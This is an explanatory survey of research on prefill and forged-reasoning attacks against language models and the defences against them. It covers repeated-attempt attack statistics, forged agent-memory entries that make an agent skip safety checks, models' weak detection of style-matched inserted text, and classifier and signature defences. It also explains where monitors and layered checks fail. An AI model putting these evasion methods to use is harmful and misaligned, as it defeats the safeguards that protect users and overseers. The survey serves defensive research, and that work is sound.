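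RECAP's whole-trace test let the model write the first words of the answer, so its 98% result doesn't show what would happen if the attacker wrote those words too. Someone could train a model on both kinds of forced text at once, and Haiku's result suggests that resistance to the combination is possible. But that result comes from 100 requests, each tried once, with attack text that wasn't designed for Haiku. Tailoring the attack can matter a lot, since Struppek and colleagues found that some open-weight reasoning models resisted generic forced starts but not tailored ones.

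### One failure in many tries

Even a very high recovery rate can fail against an attacker who keeps trying. If a model recovers 98% of the time and each try is independent, the chance of at least one failure in 50 tries is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64.$$

Real attempts are not independent, because some requests are much harder for the model than others. A model that fails on 2% of attempts might fail occasionally on every request, or it might always fail on the same few requests and never on the rest, in which case retrying a request doesn't help the attacker.

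Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model the situations in between. They assume that each request has its own chance of failure, drawn from a Beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For a large number of tries $N$, the share of requests with at least one failure is then approximately

$$1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

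where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. A small $\alpha$ means that many requests have a failure rate close to zero, so the total rises slowly. The next table uses the exact version of their formula for four hypothetical models that all fail on 2% of single tries.

| How the failures are spread | 1 try | 50 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally over all requests | 2% | 64% | almost 100% |
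| Unevenly ($\alpha = 0.4$, $\beta = 19.6$) | 2% | 40% | 80% |
| Very unevenly ($\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta = 4.9$) | 2% | 22% | 42% |
| Only on 2% of requests, which always fail | 2% | 2% | 2% |

A single-try score of 98% is compatible with every row, so we can infer very little from it about the risk from repeated tries. But the curve can be estimated. Using 100 tries per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the attack success rate after 1,000 tries to within 1.7 percentage points on average. They tested attacks in the prompt, not forged reasoning traces, and nobody knows which row best matches forged traces.

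An attacker who learns from each failure can also do better than the table's figures, because each try is more likely to succeed than the last. So 64% is neither an upper nor a lower limit.

Trying each request only once can miss harmful answers. In the main test in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), a judge model found no harmful answers from Llama-2-7B to 50 plain harmful requests. When Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each request, the judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. Some of those may be the judge's mistakes, which also accumulate with more samples. A judge that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers would flag at least one of 100 harmless answers about 63% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that studies give every attack the same number of responses, check the judge, and report how failures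 accumulate.

The reset test can't fill this gap. It has only three rounds, all within one context and with essentially the same bad start, so it measures whether a recovery lasts, not how often a fresh attempt would succeed. The whole-trace test can't either, because the model always picked its most likely next token. Rerunning the test would produce the same answers, and a request on which the model complied 30% of the time under normal sampling could count as perfectly safe.

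### Defences that don't trust the trace

Several defences from 2026 assume that a trace may be forged. *TraceGuard* (2026) uses a separate model, trained on evasive examples, to check the logic of a trace before other software acts on it. *SFCoT* (2026) checks each reasoning step as the model writes it, and rewrites or cuts off the unsafe ones. Neither relies on the reasoning model to detect flaws in the trace.

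*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) deals with AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps. A language model retains nothing from one call to the next, so an agent has to reread a record of its earlier work. An attacker who alters that record is in effect writing the agent's reasoning. The attacker might add a false entry that a safety check is complete, so that the agent skips it. The defence compares such entries with a separate, tamper-resistant log of the actions the agent actually took.

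False entries succeeded 98% to 100% of the time on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but only 44% of the time on the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. According to the paper, this is because more capable agents follow the claims in their records more faithfully. Greater capability seems to have made models worse at rejecting forged reasoning here.

The log is a good solution because better wording can't change what happened. But it only works for claims about events, such as whether a safety check took place. Whether a request is harmful is a judgement, so no record can refute a forged trace that argues for complying.

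### When the attacker controls generation or the weights

All the tests so far let the model's recovery stand once it happens. Someone who runs the model privately can simply delete it and generate again from the text before it. If the model recovers with probability $r$ each time, and the attempts are independent, the attacker needs on average

$$\frac{1}{1-r}$$

attempts to get past that point. That is 50 attempts at a recovery rate of 98%, and 1,000 at 99.9%. Better training raises the price, but it has to make failure extraordinarily rare before the price matters to someone with their own hardware.

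The attacker still needs the model to write part of the text, because the point of the attack is to get something the attacker couldn't have written. A long answer may give the model several chances to correct itself, each of which forces the attacker to make more attempts. But the attacker can keep every stretch that succeeds and retry only the ones that fail, so the total number of attempts is the sum of those needed for each stretch, not the product. Recovery training can't change this, because the model has no way to make its correction permanent.

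An attacker who controls the weights can skip these attempts. A model needs a tendency to refuse in order to recover, and brief fine-tuning on harmful examples can remove most of that tendency. The model then complies from the first word, without a forced start. A developer who releases the weights therefore can't rely on recovery to stop someone willing to alter them, however well the released version does on forged traces.

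## Can a model tell that it did not write the text it is continuing?

Some models can sometimes tell, but they rarely say so unless asked, and many open-weight models do little better than chance. Recognizing forged text would also help safety less than one might expect, because models often reject a harmful opening without identifying it as someone else's, and sometimes go along with an opening that they later disown.

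### What a model has to go on

A language model has to infer from the text whether it wrote it, because it has no log of which tokens it generated. The provider's software could keep one, but the model wouldn't see it. *J-Anchor* (2026), a paper on defending against forced starts, states formally that each prediction depends on all the text so far, forced or not. The role direction that Tsui found inside two models doesn't help, because it tracks whose turn the text is in, not who wrote it.

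One clue is how surprising the text is to the model. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) had five chat models read answers to the same 20 prompts, some written by the model itself and some by the other four. Every model predicted the next token more confidently when reading its own answers. The effect was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and in a base model. They traced part of the effect to an internal signal of how unexpected the latest token was.

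A model can also compare the text with what it was about to say. When asked to think of a food and describe it, Llama-3.1-70B mostly settles on one before it writes the first word. If researchers forced it to start on a different food, it could often report this when asked. They then replaced its stored computations for the user's prompt with those for a prompt that named a particular food, such as haggis. This made the model disown an answer it had written freely if the foods differed, and accept a forced answer if they matched. So the model has something like a record of what it intended to write, although it has no record of what it wrote. This is good causal evidence, but it comes from one model and at most eight topics.

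*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) replaced the word "the" with an unrelated word whenever one of 19 open-weight models wrote it. In all 19, the text that followed became harder to predict, which is a signal of surprise. Depending on the model, 1% to 46% of replies remarked on the odd word, but fewer than one in 1,000 said that a word had been substituted. The models tended to invent an innocent explanation instead. One apologized for writing "rowboat" and explained what it had meant to say. What the models reported did not depend on the surprise signal, so a model can register that something is odd without being able to say what happened. The signal isn't evidence that the models detected tampering, though, since an odd word makes the next words harder to predict whoever wrote it.

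### Asking the model

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can distinguish their own earlier output from text that someone else inserted or changed. The main test used harmless choices, such as between indie and blockbuster games, because a model that rejects a harmful opening may only be refusing the harmful content. It kept only the questions that a model answered the same way in seven different wordings.

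The researchers then inserted text that argued for the other option. They put it in the model's reasoning, the opening of its answer or an earlier answer in the conversation. (For the commercial models, the "reasoning" was a visible block in the answer, not the hidden trace.) The model had written the inserted text in a separate session, where it was told to argue for that option. After the model had continued from the text, the researchers explained that someone might have tampered with its output and asked whether all of it was genuine. The model had to reply immediately, without reasoning.

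Claude Opus 4.5 detected 34% of the insertions in its reasoning, 35% of those in its answer and 9% of those in an earlier answer, and it never flagged genuine text as inserted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected 89% of the insertions in its reasoning and 66% of those in its answer, and it flagged genuine text as inserted in at most 4% of genuine cases. Four of the eight models, including DeepSeek V3 and Gemma 3 27B, detected almost nothing.

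Detection depends heavily on whether and how the model is asked. When Opus could reason before replying, it detected about 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. When the question didn't mention attacks, it detected fewer insertions than in the main test. In a separate experiment, 14 models continued conversations in which the researchers had replaced one of the assistant's messages, and fewer than 1% of the continuations mentioned tampering. This result is the most relevant to forced starts, because an attacker won't ask the model whether its text is genuine.

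Models also have trouble detecting changes to a real reasoning trace. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered the traces of four large open-weight models on science, mathematics and general knowledge questions. The models did only modestly better than chance when warned of possible changes, and no better than chance without the warning. They often missed the deletion of half the trace or its replacement with another model's.

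The models were also about as good at detecting changes to other models' traces as to their own, so they were probably noticing that the reasoning was abnormal rather than recognizing that they hadn't written it. When told that someone had inserted an irrelevant step, they found it 42.5% to 89.5% of the time on one set of questions. But a competent forger would not insert an irrelevant step, and the models almost never found a paraphrased or missing one.

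### Recognizing harm or recognizing authorship

Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, studied the same question for harmful text. They gave ten open-weight models 1,085 harmful requests, forced the start of each answer, let the model finish, and asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" When the forced start had changed whether the response was safe, the models claimed an average of 25.3% of the time that they had intended the response.

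That sounds as if they recognized three-quarters of the forgeries. But on the same requests, they claimed only about 48% of the responses they had written without interference. A model that apologizes whenever anyone questions it will disown forced text too. Nguyen and colleagues therefore measure the difference,

$$\Delta = P(\text{claims} \mid \text{own response}) - P(\text{claims} \mid \text{forced response}),$$

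which ranged from −9 points for the smallest Gemma model to 74 for Qwen3-14B. The answers also depended on the question. When asked whether anyone had tampered with the response, the Qwen3 models nearly always said no, whether or not the start was forced.

A model could produce a large difference just by disowning harmful text. To check this, the researchers also had the models continue harmless openings about unrelated subjects, such as photosynthesis. The table gives the share of responses that each model claimed as intended, across all requests.

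| Model | Own response | Harmful forced start | Harmless forced start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.2% | 28.5% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.7% | 40.6% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.9% | 42.1% | 84.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 37.5% | 27.4% | 21.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 48.5% | 35.4% | 14.2% |

The two Qwen models attributed the harmless forced text to themselves as often as their own text, even though the forced text was unrelated to the request. They were evidently reacting to harmful content rather than to authorship. The Gemma models denied writing the harmless text most often, perhaps because they detected that it wasn't theirs or because it was irrelevant to the request.

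The researchers then removed the refusal direction, the direction in a model's activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. If $r$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, they replaced each weight matrix $W$ that adds to the model's internal state with

$$W' = W - r\,r^{\top}W,$$

so that the matrix could no longer write anything along $r$. In all six models they edited, $\Delta$ fell to within six points of zero. Llama-3.1-8B went from claiming 29% of forced responses to claiming 61%, the same as for its own.

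The fall in $\Delta$ overstates how much the models' apparent self-knowledge depends on the refusal direction. Without that direction, a model probably complies with many harmful requests by itself, so its own responses become more like the forced ones. The rise in Llama's claims is better evidence, because it means the model stopped denying that it wrote harmful text. Removing a random direction also reduced $\Delta$ in several models. Averaged over ten random directions, $\Delta$ fell from 27.6 to 10.9 points in Llama-3.1-8B and disappeared in Qwen3-14B. But in Gemma-3-27B, removing random directions didn't reduce it, while removing the refusal direction nearly eliminated it. Much of what looks like self-knowledge in these models therefore seems to come from the refusal mechanism, but the edit is not specific enough to show that all of it does.

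### Does awareness lead to recovery?

Wang and colleagues also measured resistance, meaning how often a model moved away from the position in the inserted text. Resistance had almost no correlation with detection (0.08) across models and conditions.

Detection and resistance depend on different things. When another model rewrote the inserted text in its own style, the odds of detection rose about fivefold for Opus 4.5, sixfold for Sonnet 4.5 and 23-fold for Haiku 4.5, but resistance barely changed. Resistance depended mainly on whether the text argued against the model's usual choice. When it did, the odds of resistance were 6.5 to 32 times higher across all eight models. The models seem to have resisted the text because it conflicted with their usual choice, regardless of who wrote it.

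The gap between resistance and detection was even wider in a test on ethical questions and statements about seeking power. Opus resisted 87% of the insertions in its reasoning, up from 49% on the harmless choices, while its detection fell almost to chance. Almost none of the 493 resisting responses attributed the text to someone else. Some objected to the question, and others treated the inserted text as the model's own mistake. This is encouraging for recovery. The library chatbot can abandon "The murderer turns out to be" because a name would spoil the ending, without knowing who wrote those words.

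A model can also accept a forced opening to its answer and later disown it. Opus did this in 28% of trials with such an opening. But Opus was asked about the opening only after it had answered, so it may not have noticed anything while writing, and accepting the wrong preference about video games is harmless. The result is therefore only weak evidence that a model would knowingly continue a harmful forgery.

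Nguyen and colleagues tested this more directly by training nine models to claim their own responses and disown forced ones afterwards. The training increased $\Delta$ in all six models with at least 8 billion parameters, mainly because they claimed more of their own responses. But it did not teach the models to abandon forced text while generating. Forced starts succeeded more often against most of the models after training, and for Gemma-3-27B the attack success rate rose from 39.6% to as much as 68.2%. The researchers suggest that this happens because the same weights produce both the self-report and the continuation. The cause may also be fine-tuning in general, since harmless fine-tuning removed most of a Gemma model's trained recovery in the *Any-Depth Alignment* tests.

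The best evidence that awareness helps comes from warning the model in advance. When Wang and colleagues told Opus that its output might contain inserted text, its resistance rose by 17 to 45 points and its detection by 24 to 28. But the warning also told Opus not to let such text steer it, so that instruction, rather than awareness, may explain the gains.

The warning also made Opus more likely to wrongly move away from an earlier answer that was genuine, raising the rate from 1% to 12%. If one conversation in 100 contained a forgery, a 12% rate would produce about 12 false alarms for every forgery caught, even if the model caught them all. Some models make this kind of error even without a warning. Opus 4.6, for example, disowned most of its own successful work on a set of programming tasks.

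Even perfect detection would not be enough for a model to decide whether to continue. When a developer supplies the first words of an answer to set its format, the model should continue even though it didn't write them, so it has to judge the content to distinguish this case from an attack. If an attacker controls only the prompt, the model writes the unsafe text itself, and correctly recognising the text as its own gives it no reason to stop. Recognising it might even make the model less likely to stop, since the models Khullar and colleagues studied rated their own actions leniently.

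### When the forgery matches the model's style

Models rarely detect inserted text that imitates their own style, at least on harmless questions. When Wang and colleagues gave the writer of the inserted text five of the target model's ordinary answers to imitate, Opus's detection rates fell from 34%, 35% and 9% to 6%, 0% and 0%. Sonnet's fell from 89% to 4% for reasoning and from 66% to 3% for answer openings. Resistance also fell, but by less. Detection was much higher when the style was very different from the model's own. Opus detected 93% of insertions in pirate dialect, and Gemma 3 27B, which otherwise detected almost nothing, detected 96% of those in cutesy internet slang.

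There is a limit to what any detector could do with the text alone. Suppose that the model would choose the next token $v$ with probability $p(v)$ and a forger with probability $q(v)$. Even for a detector that knows both, the average evidence of forgery from each forged token is

$$\sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)},$$

which is zero when the forger's probabilities match the model's. An attacker with a copy of the model can come close to this by having the model write most of the text.

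On a harmful request, the first few words of a forged reply would still show, in principle, that the model did not write them, because a model that normally refuses gives a compliant opening a very low probability. The rest of the forgery can be entirely typical of the model. Qi and colleagues found that safety training changed a model's predictions mostly at the first few tokens, which fits this account. A long forgery in the model's own style would therefore contain little more evidence than a short one. This is an inference from the formula, not a measured result, and Wang and colleagues' imitation test did not use harmful requests.

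Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that a defence could be built on a model's sensitivity to forced text, but this is still conjecture. Comparing the text with what the model intended to say seems more promising than relying on the surprise signal, because an attacker who copies the model's style still has to change what it was going to say. But their experiments showed the model making this comparison only on harmless topics, and only when it had instructions to check.

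## What do outside checks add?

Outside checks can stop harm that recovery misses, because they don't rely on the model to detect problems in its own text. A provider can refuse forced starts, verify that returned reasoning is genuine, and run a classifier that cuts off a harmful answer partway through. These protections work only while the provider controls the machines that run the model.

### Refusing forced starts

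The simplest protection is to reject any request that supplies the start of the answer. According to *Thinking*, a current Anthropic developer guide, the company's API returns an error for such requests to Claude 4.6 and later models. Earlier Claude models accept them only with reasoning switched off. The software around the model enforces these restrictions.

This restriction also makes recovery more valuable. Someone who runs a model privately can delete a refusal and have the model continue from the text before it. On a service that doesn't let users write the start of the model's answer, an attacker can only resend the request, and the model writes a new answer from the first word.

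Rejecting these requests needs almost no computation and doesn't make the model refuse ordinary questions. But it blocks harmless forced starts along with harmful ones. Anthropic's older guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommended forced starts for skipping preambles, fixing the format of an answer and keeping a character consistent in role-play. Developers who relied on them now have to get the same results in other ways.

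The restriction also has to cover every interface to the model. Brůna and colleagues found one provider that had stopped accepting forced starts in one interface but not in another. They also point out that a prompt can influence how an answer begins. The model still writes that opening itself, so it can refuse at the first word.

### Verifying returned reasoning

Models retain nothing between requests, so a developer's software normally resends the whole conversation each time, sometimes including the model's earlier reasoning. An attacker could therefore insert reasoning the model never wrote. Anthropic's interface attaches an encrypted copy of the reasoning, called a signature, and uses it to verify that Claude generated the reasoning.

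Newer Claude models have a stricter check. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the interface ties each block of reasoning to the instructions, tools and messages that came before it, to the models that can read it and, in some cases, to the account that produced it. If someone changes an earlier message, any reasoning that followed that message fails the check. The interface then either rejects the request or removes that reasoning and continues.

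Models are bad at telling whether text in their output was inserted, especially when it imitates their style. A signature check doesn't depend on style, so it rejects even a perfect imitation.

A valid signature shows only that the model wrote the reasoning, not that the reasoning is safe. If a prompt leads the model to plan something dangerous, that plan also gets a valid signature, and only recovery or a check on the content can deal with it.

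Anthropic introduced the stricter check for a different purpose, to hinder unauthorized distillation, according to its help article also called *Preserved thinking*. In distillation, someone trains a model on another model's outputs. The check covers all accounts that use Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. For four other models, it covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026.

The main burden of verification falls on honest developers whose software edits earlier turns, for example to shorten a long conversation. They can have the affected reasoning removed, but the model may then write significantly more text. Verification can also go wrong. In an incident that Anthropic reported in *Elevated errors* (2026), responses from one cloud platform could cause signature errors when developers sent them to another.

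### Reading the output as it appears

A streaming classifier scores a model's output for harm while the model is still writing, and the system stops the output if the score gets too high. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe such a system, which they built at Anthropic. They wrote rules describing permitted and restricted content, had language models generate examples of both, and trained one classifier on prompts and another on outputs.

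After every token, the output classifier estimates whether the *complete* output will be harmful. For an output $t_{1:T}$ with the label $y$ (1 if harmful, 0 if not), the main part of its training loss is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{BCE}\big(y,\; P(y=1 \mid t_{1:k})\big),$$

where BCE, or binary cross-entropy, penalizes confident wrong predictions most heavily. A classifier trained this way could stop the library chatbot at "The murderer turns out to be", before the name. That would avoid the problem of turning back too late.

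In automated tests using attacks held out from training, the system refused more than 95% of attempts with the classifiers, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers increased the refusal rate for ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%.

Sharma and colleagues also invited 405 people to attack a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. But the prototype refused far more harmless requests than the later version, so the two versions' results don't describe a single system. One apparent success came from a software fault that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had raised an alarm, which shows that a check also depends on the software that acts on it.

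In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could get past the two separate classifiers by disguising the request, the answer or both, so they trained a classifier to read the two together. To reduce computation, they added a probe, a simple linear formula applied to activations that the main model has already computed.

The table compares four versions. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

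| System | Computing cost relative to the first | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and outputs | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one if needed | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined if needed | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

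The reduction in cost is the clearest result. In the last system, the probe checks all traffic and passes only about 5.5% of it to the larger classifier. If the first system adds about 24% to the cost of running a model, as it did in Sharma and colleagues' test, the last adds less than 1%.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from the earlier paper, but their own version of the older system refused only 0.073%, which makes the improvement smaller. Either way, false refusals are very rare, and some of the refusals in the 0.05% may have been correct.

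The evidence for greater robustness is weaker because it rests on so few vulnerabilities. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities. If attempts were independent, the chance of finding no more than one at that rate would be about 12%. The systems also protected different Claude models. Expert attackers outside the reward programme found attacks on the third system that worked across the whole subject, although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

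Other testers have had similar results. The UK's AI Security Institute found ways past the safeguards of every system it tested, according to the government's December 2025 announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But the time it needed to find a general method of doing so rose from minutes to several hours between model generations.

A classifier that reads unfinished text also has to avoid false alarms at the start of an answer. If the same harmless opening leads to a spoiler half the time, ordinary training would push the opening's harm score towards 50%. In its comparisons, *NExT-Guard* (2026) counts a whole output as unsafe if there is a single alarm at any point, so a long output has many chances to trigger a false one.

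Cunningham and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging the probe's score over 16 tokens and giving each position the weight

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s}}$$

in the training loss, where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score. Positions with little sign of harm get almost no weight, so the probe can rate a harmless opening as harmless even if the answer later becomes harmful. A confident false alarm gets a heavy weight and a large penalty.

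### Reading the reasoning trace

Alibaba's Qwen team has publicly released a streaming guard that developers outside Anthropic can use. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes how it labels every token as safe, controversial or unsafe, much like the guard in Self-ReSET's training. Its average accuracy score is only about two points lower than that of a version that waits for the complete answer.

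The guard is slower to detect harm in reasoning traces than in answers. In about 86% of 813 answers, it first raised an alarm in the sentence that human annotators had marked as the first unsafe one. In about 67% of 569 outputs that included a trace, it raised the alarm within 128 tokens. In the other third, a reader could see roughly a hundred words or more of unsafe text before any alarm. Zhao and colleagues also warn that deliberately disguised content may get past the guard.

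A guard uses less compute if it reads each token only once. One that rereads the whole answer so far after every 32 new tokens has to process 16,896 tokens for a 1,024-token answer, about 16 times as many.

A guard that reads the trace can flag a dangerous plan only if the model writes the plan there. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Classifiers can still read the final answer, and probes can still read the model's activations, but neither gives a person a readable account of the model's plan.

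### Separating detection from recovery

After a check raises an alarm, the system can end the answer with a fixed refusal or let the model try again. Zhao and colleagues tested the second option with Qwen3-4B. After an alarm, their system went back to an earlier point and prompted the model to reflect before continuing, with up to five retries. It held back 40 tokens at a time so it could discard unsafe text.

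The safety score rose from 47.5% to 85.7% with reasoning switched off and from 43.8% to 72.0% with it on. A second judge gave higher scores but also found a large improvement. Users waited for an average of 70 extra tokens without reasoning and 101 with it. The judge's ratings of answer quality also rose. These scores don't show whether the remaining failures came from the guard missing the harm or from the model failing to correct itself.

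*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) tested detection and correction separately on mathematics problems. Four open-weight models with 7 to 15 billion parameters solved the problems step by step. After each step, they stated how confident they were that it was right and that they were still on track. Claude Opus 5.5, which had the correct solutions, then located the first mistake in each failed attempt.

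The models were poor at detecting their own errors. Their average confidence at the first mistake was still between 95% and 99.9%. Theron also measured how often a wrong step got a lower confidence rating than a right one at the same point in the solution, counting ties as half. The result was 50% to 56%, where 50% is chance. Guessing that later steps are more likely to be wrong did better, at 69% to 74%.

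Theron next cut the solutions off at the first mistake, replaced the confidence ratings with either 95% or 10%, and had the models continue. The ratings did not indicate what the mistake was. To measure the harm from false alarms, Theron did the same after correct steps. The table shows how often the models reached the right answer when they were also instructed to re-examine their work if confidence fell below 50%.

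| Model | After a wrong step: 95% rating | After a wrong step: 10% rating | After a right step: 95% rating | After a right step: 10% rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.0% | 38.0% | 89.8% | 84.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.6% | 32.5% | 76.2% | 53.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.9% | 9.4% | 69.3% | 58.3% |
| Phi-4 | 3.5% | 38.5% | 90.3% | 81.2% |

A low confidence rating improved correction in all four models, even without the instruction. This fits earlier evidence that external feedback helps with reasoning. The models still solved fewer than 40% of the problems, even though the signal came at exactly the right place and they had solved the same problems in other attempts. When Theron instead told them outright that the step contained an error, the best result was 43%. Llama reconsidered its work in 92% of cases after a low rating but reached the right answer in only 32.5%.

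False alarms did real damage, so an outside monitor has to be reasonably precise. Let $g$ be the gain from a low rating after a wrong step, $l$ the loss after a right one, and $\pi$ the share of alarms that are genuine. The alarms help overall if $\pi g > (1-\pi)l$, or

$$\pi > \frac{l}{g+l}.$$

For Llama, $g$ is 15.9 points and $l$ is 22.8, so at least 59% of alarms must be genuine. The threshold is 28% for Qwen and 81% for Mistral. Phi-4's is about 21%, but that figure is uncertain because it comes from only a few problems.

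These results suggest that a separate monitor should detect errors and the model should correct them. Correction should be easier in safety than in mathematics, because the model only has to refuse.

However, the detection result may not carry over. Models recognize blunt harmful requests far better than they recognized these mistakes, and reasoning models often comply despite recognizing the harm. Theron's models were small, and none was a reasoning model. They may also have had some internal signal of error that didn't affect the percentages they wrote.

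### How much two layers help

Suppose that a classifier misses 5% of harmful outputs and the model fails to recover in 10% of cases. If either layer can prevent the harm by itself, the chance that both fail is

$$P(\text{check misses}) \times P(\text{recovery fails} \mid \text{check misses}).$$

Suppose a classifier misses 5% of cases and recovery fails in 10%. If the failures are independent, both fail in $0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.5\%$ of cases. But if recovery also fails in every case that the classifier misses, both fail in $0.05 \times 1 = 5\%$, and recovery adds nothing to the classifier. Two systems with the same individual error rates can therefore have combined failure rates that differ tenfold.

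It is risky to assume that self-correction and outside checks fail independently, because an attacker will look for cases in which both fail. Disguise is an obvious method to try first. Disguised text got past Anthropic's older classifiers, and disguised reasoning defeated most of the models with recovery training.

Layers are more likely to fail independently if they work in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores were less correlated with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other, and that combining the probe with a classifier worked better than using either alone. That result doesn't cover recovery by the model itself. Interface restrictions and signatures have a clearer advantage because they don't depend on judging content, so an attacker can't get past them by disguising the harm.

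The arrangement of the layers matters too. If the classifier only alerts the model, and the model corrects itself only when alerted, both have to work. The classifier misses 5% of cases and the model fails to correct itself in 10% of the rest, so harm gets through in 14.5% of cases, compared with 5% if the classifier ends the answer itself. A provider can give the model a second chance and still avoid most of this risk by returning a fixed refusal if the new answer also triggers an alarm.

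Allowing a second attempt after an answer is flagged is worthwhile mainly because of false alarms. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of harmful requests but also flags 0.05% of harmless ones, only about 16% of its alarms are correct. Ending every flagged answer would mostly affect users with harmless requests, many of whom a second attempt could still help.

### Hosted and open-weight models

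A company that hosts a model can keep all these layers in place because the model, the classifiers and the signing keys stay on machines it controls. Users receive only output that passes the checks. The company can also close the accounts of people who keep attacking the system, which makes repeated attempts harder.

Someone who downloads an open-weight model controls everything around it. They decide whether to use Qwen3Guard, which is also available to download, and they can accept any forced start and skip any signature check. Training a check into the weights doesn't solve the problem, since they can alter the weights too.

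A company that hosts an open-weight model can still add every layer to protect against misuse by its own customers, but not by anyone who runs a separate copy.
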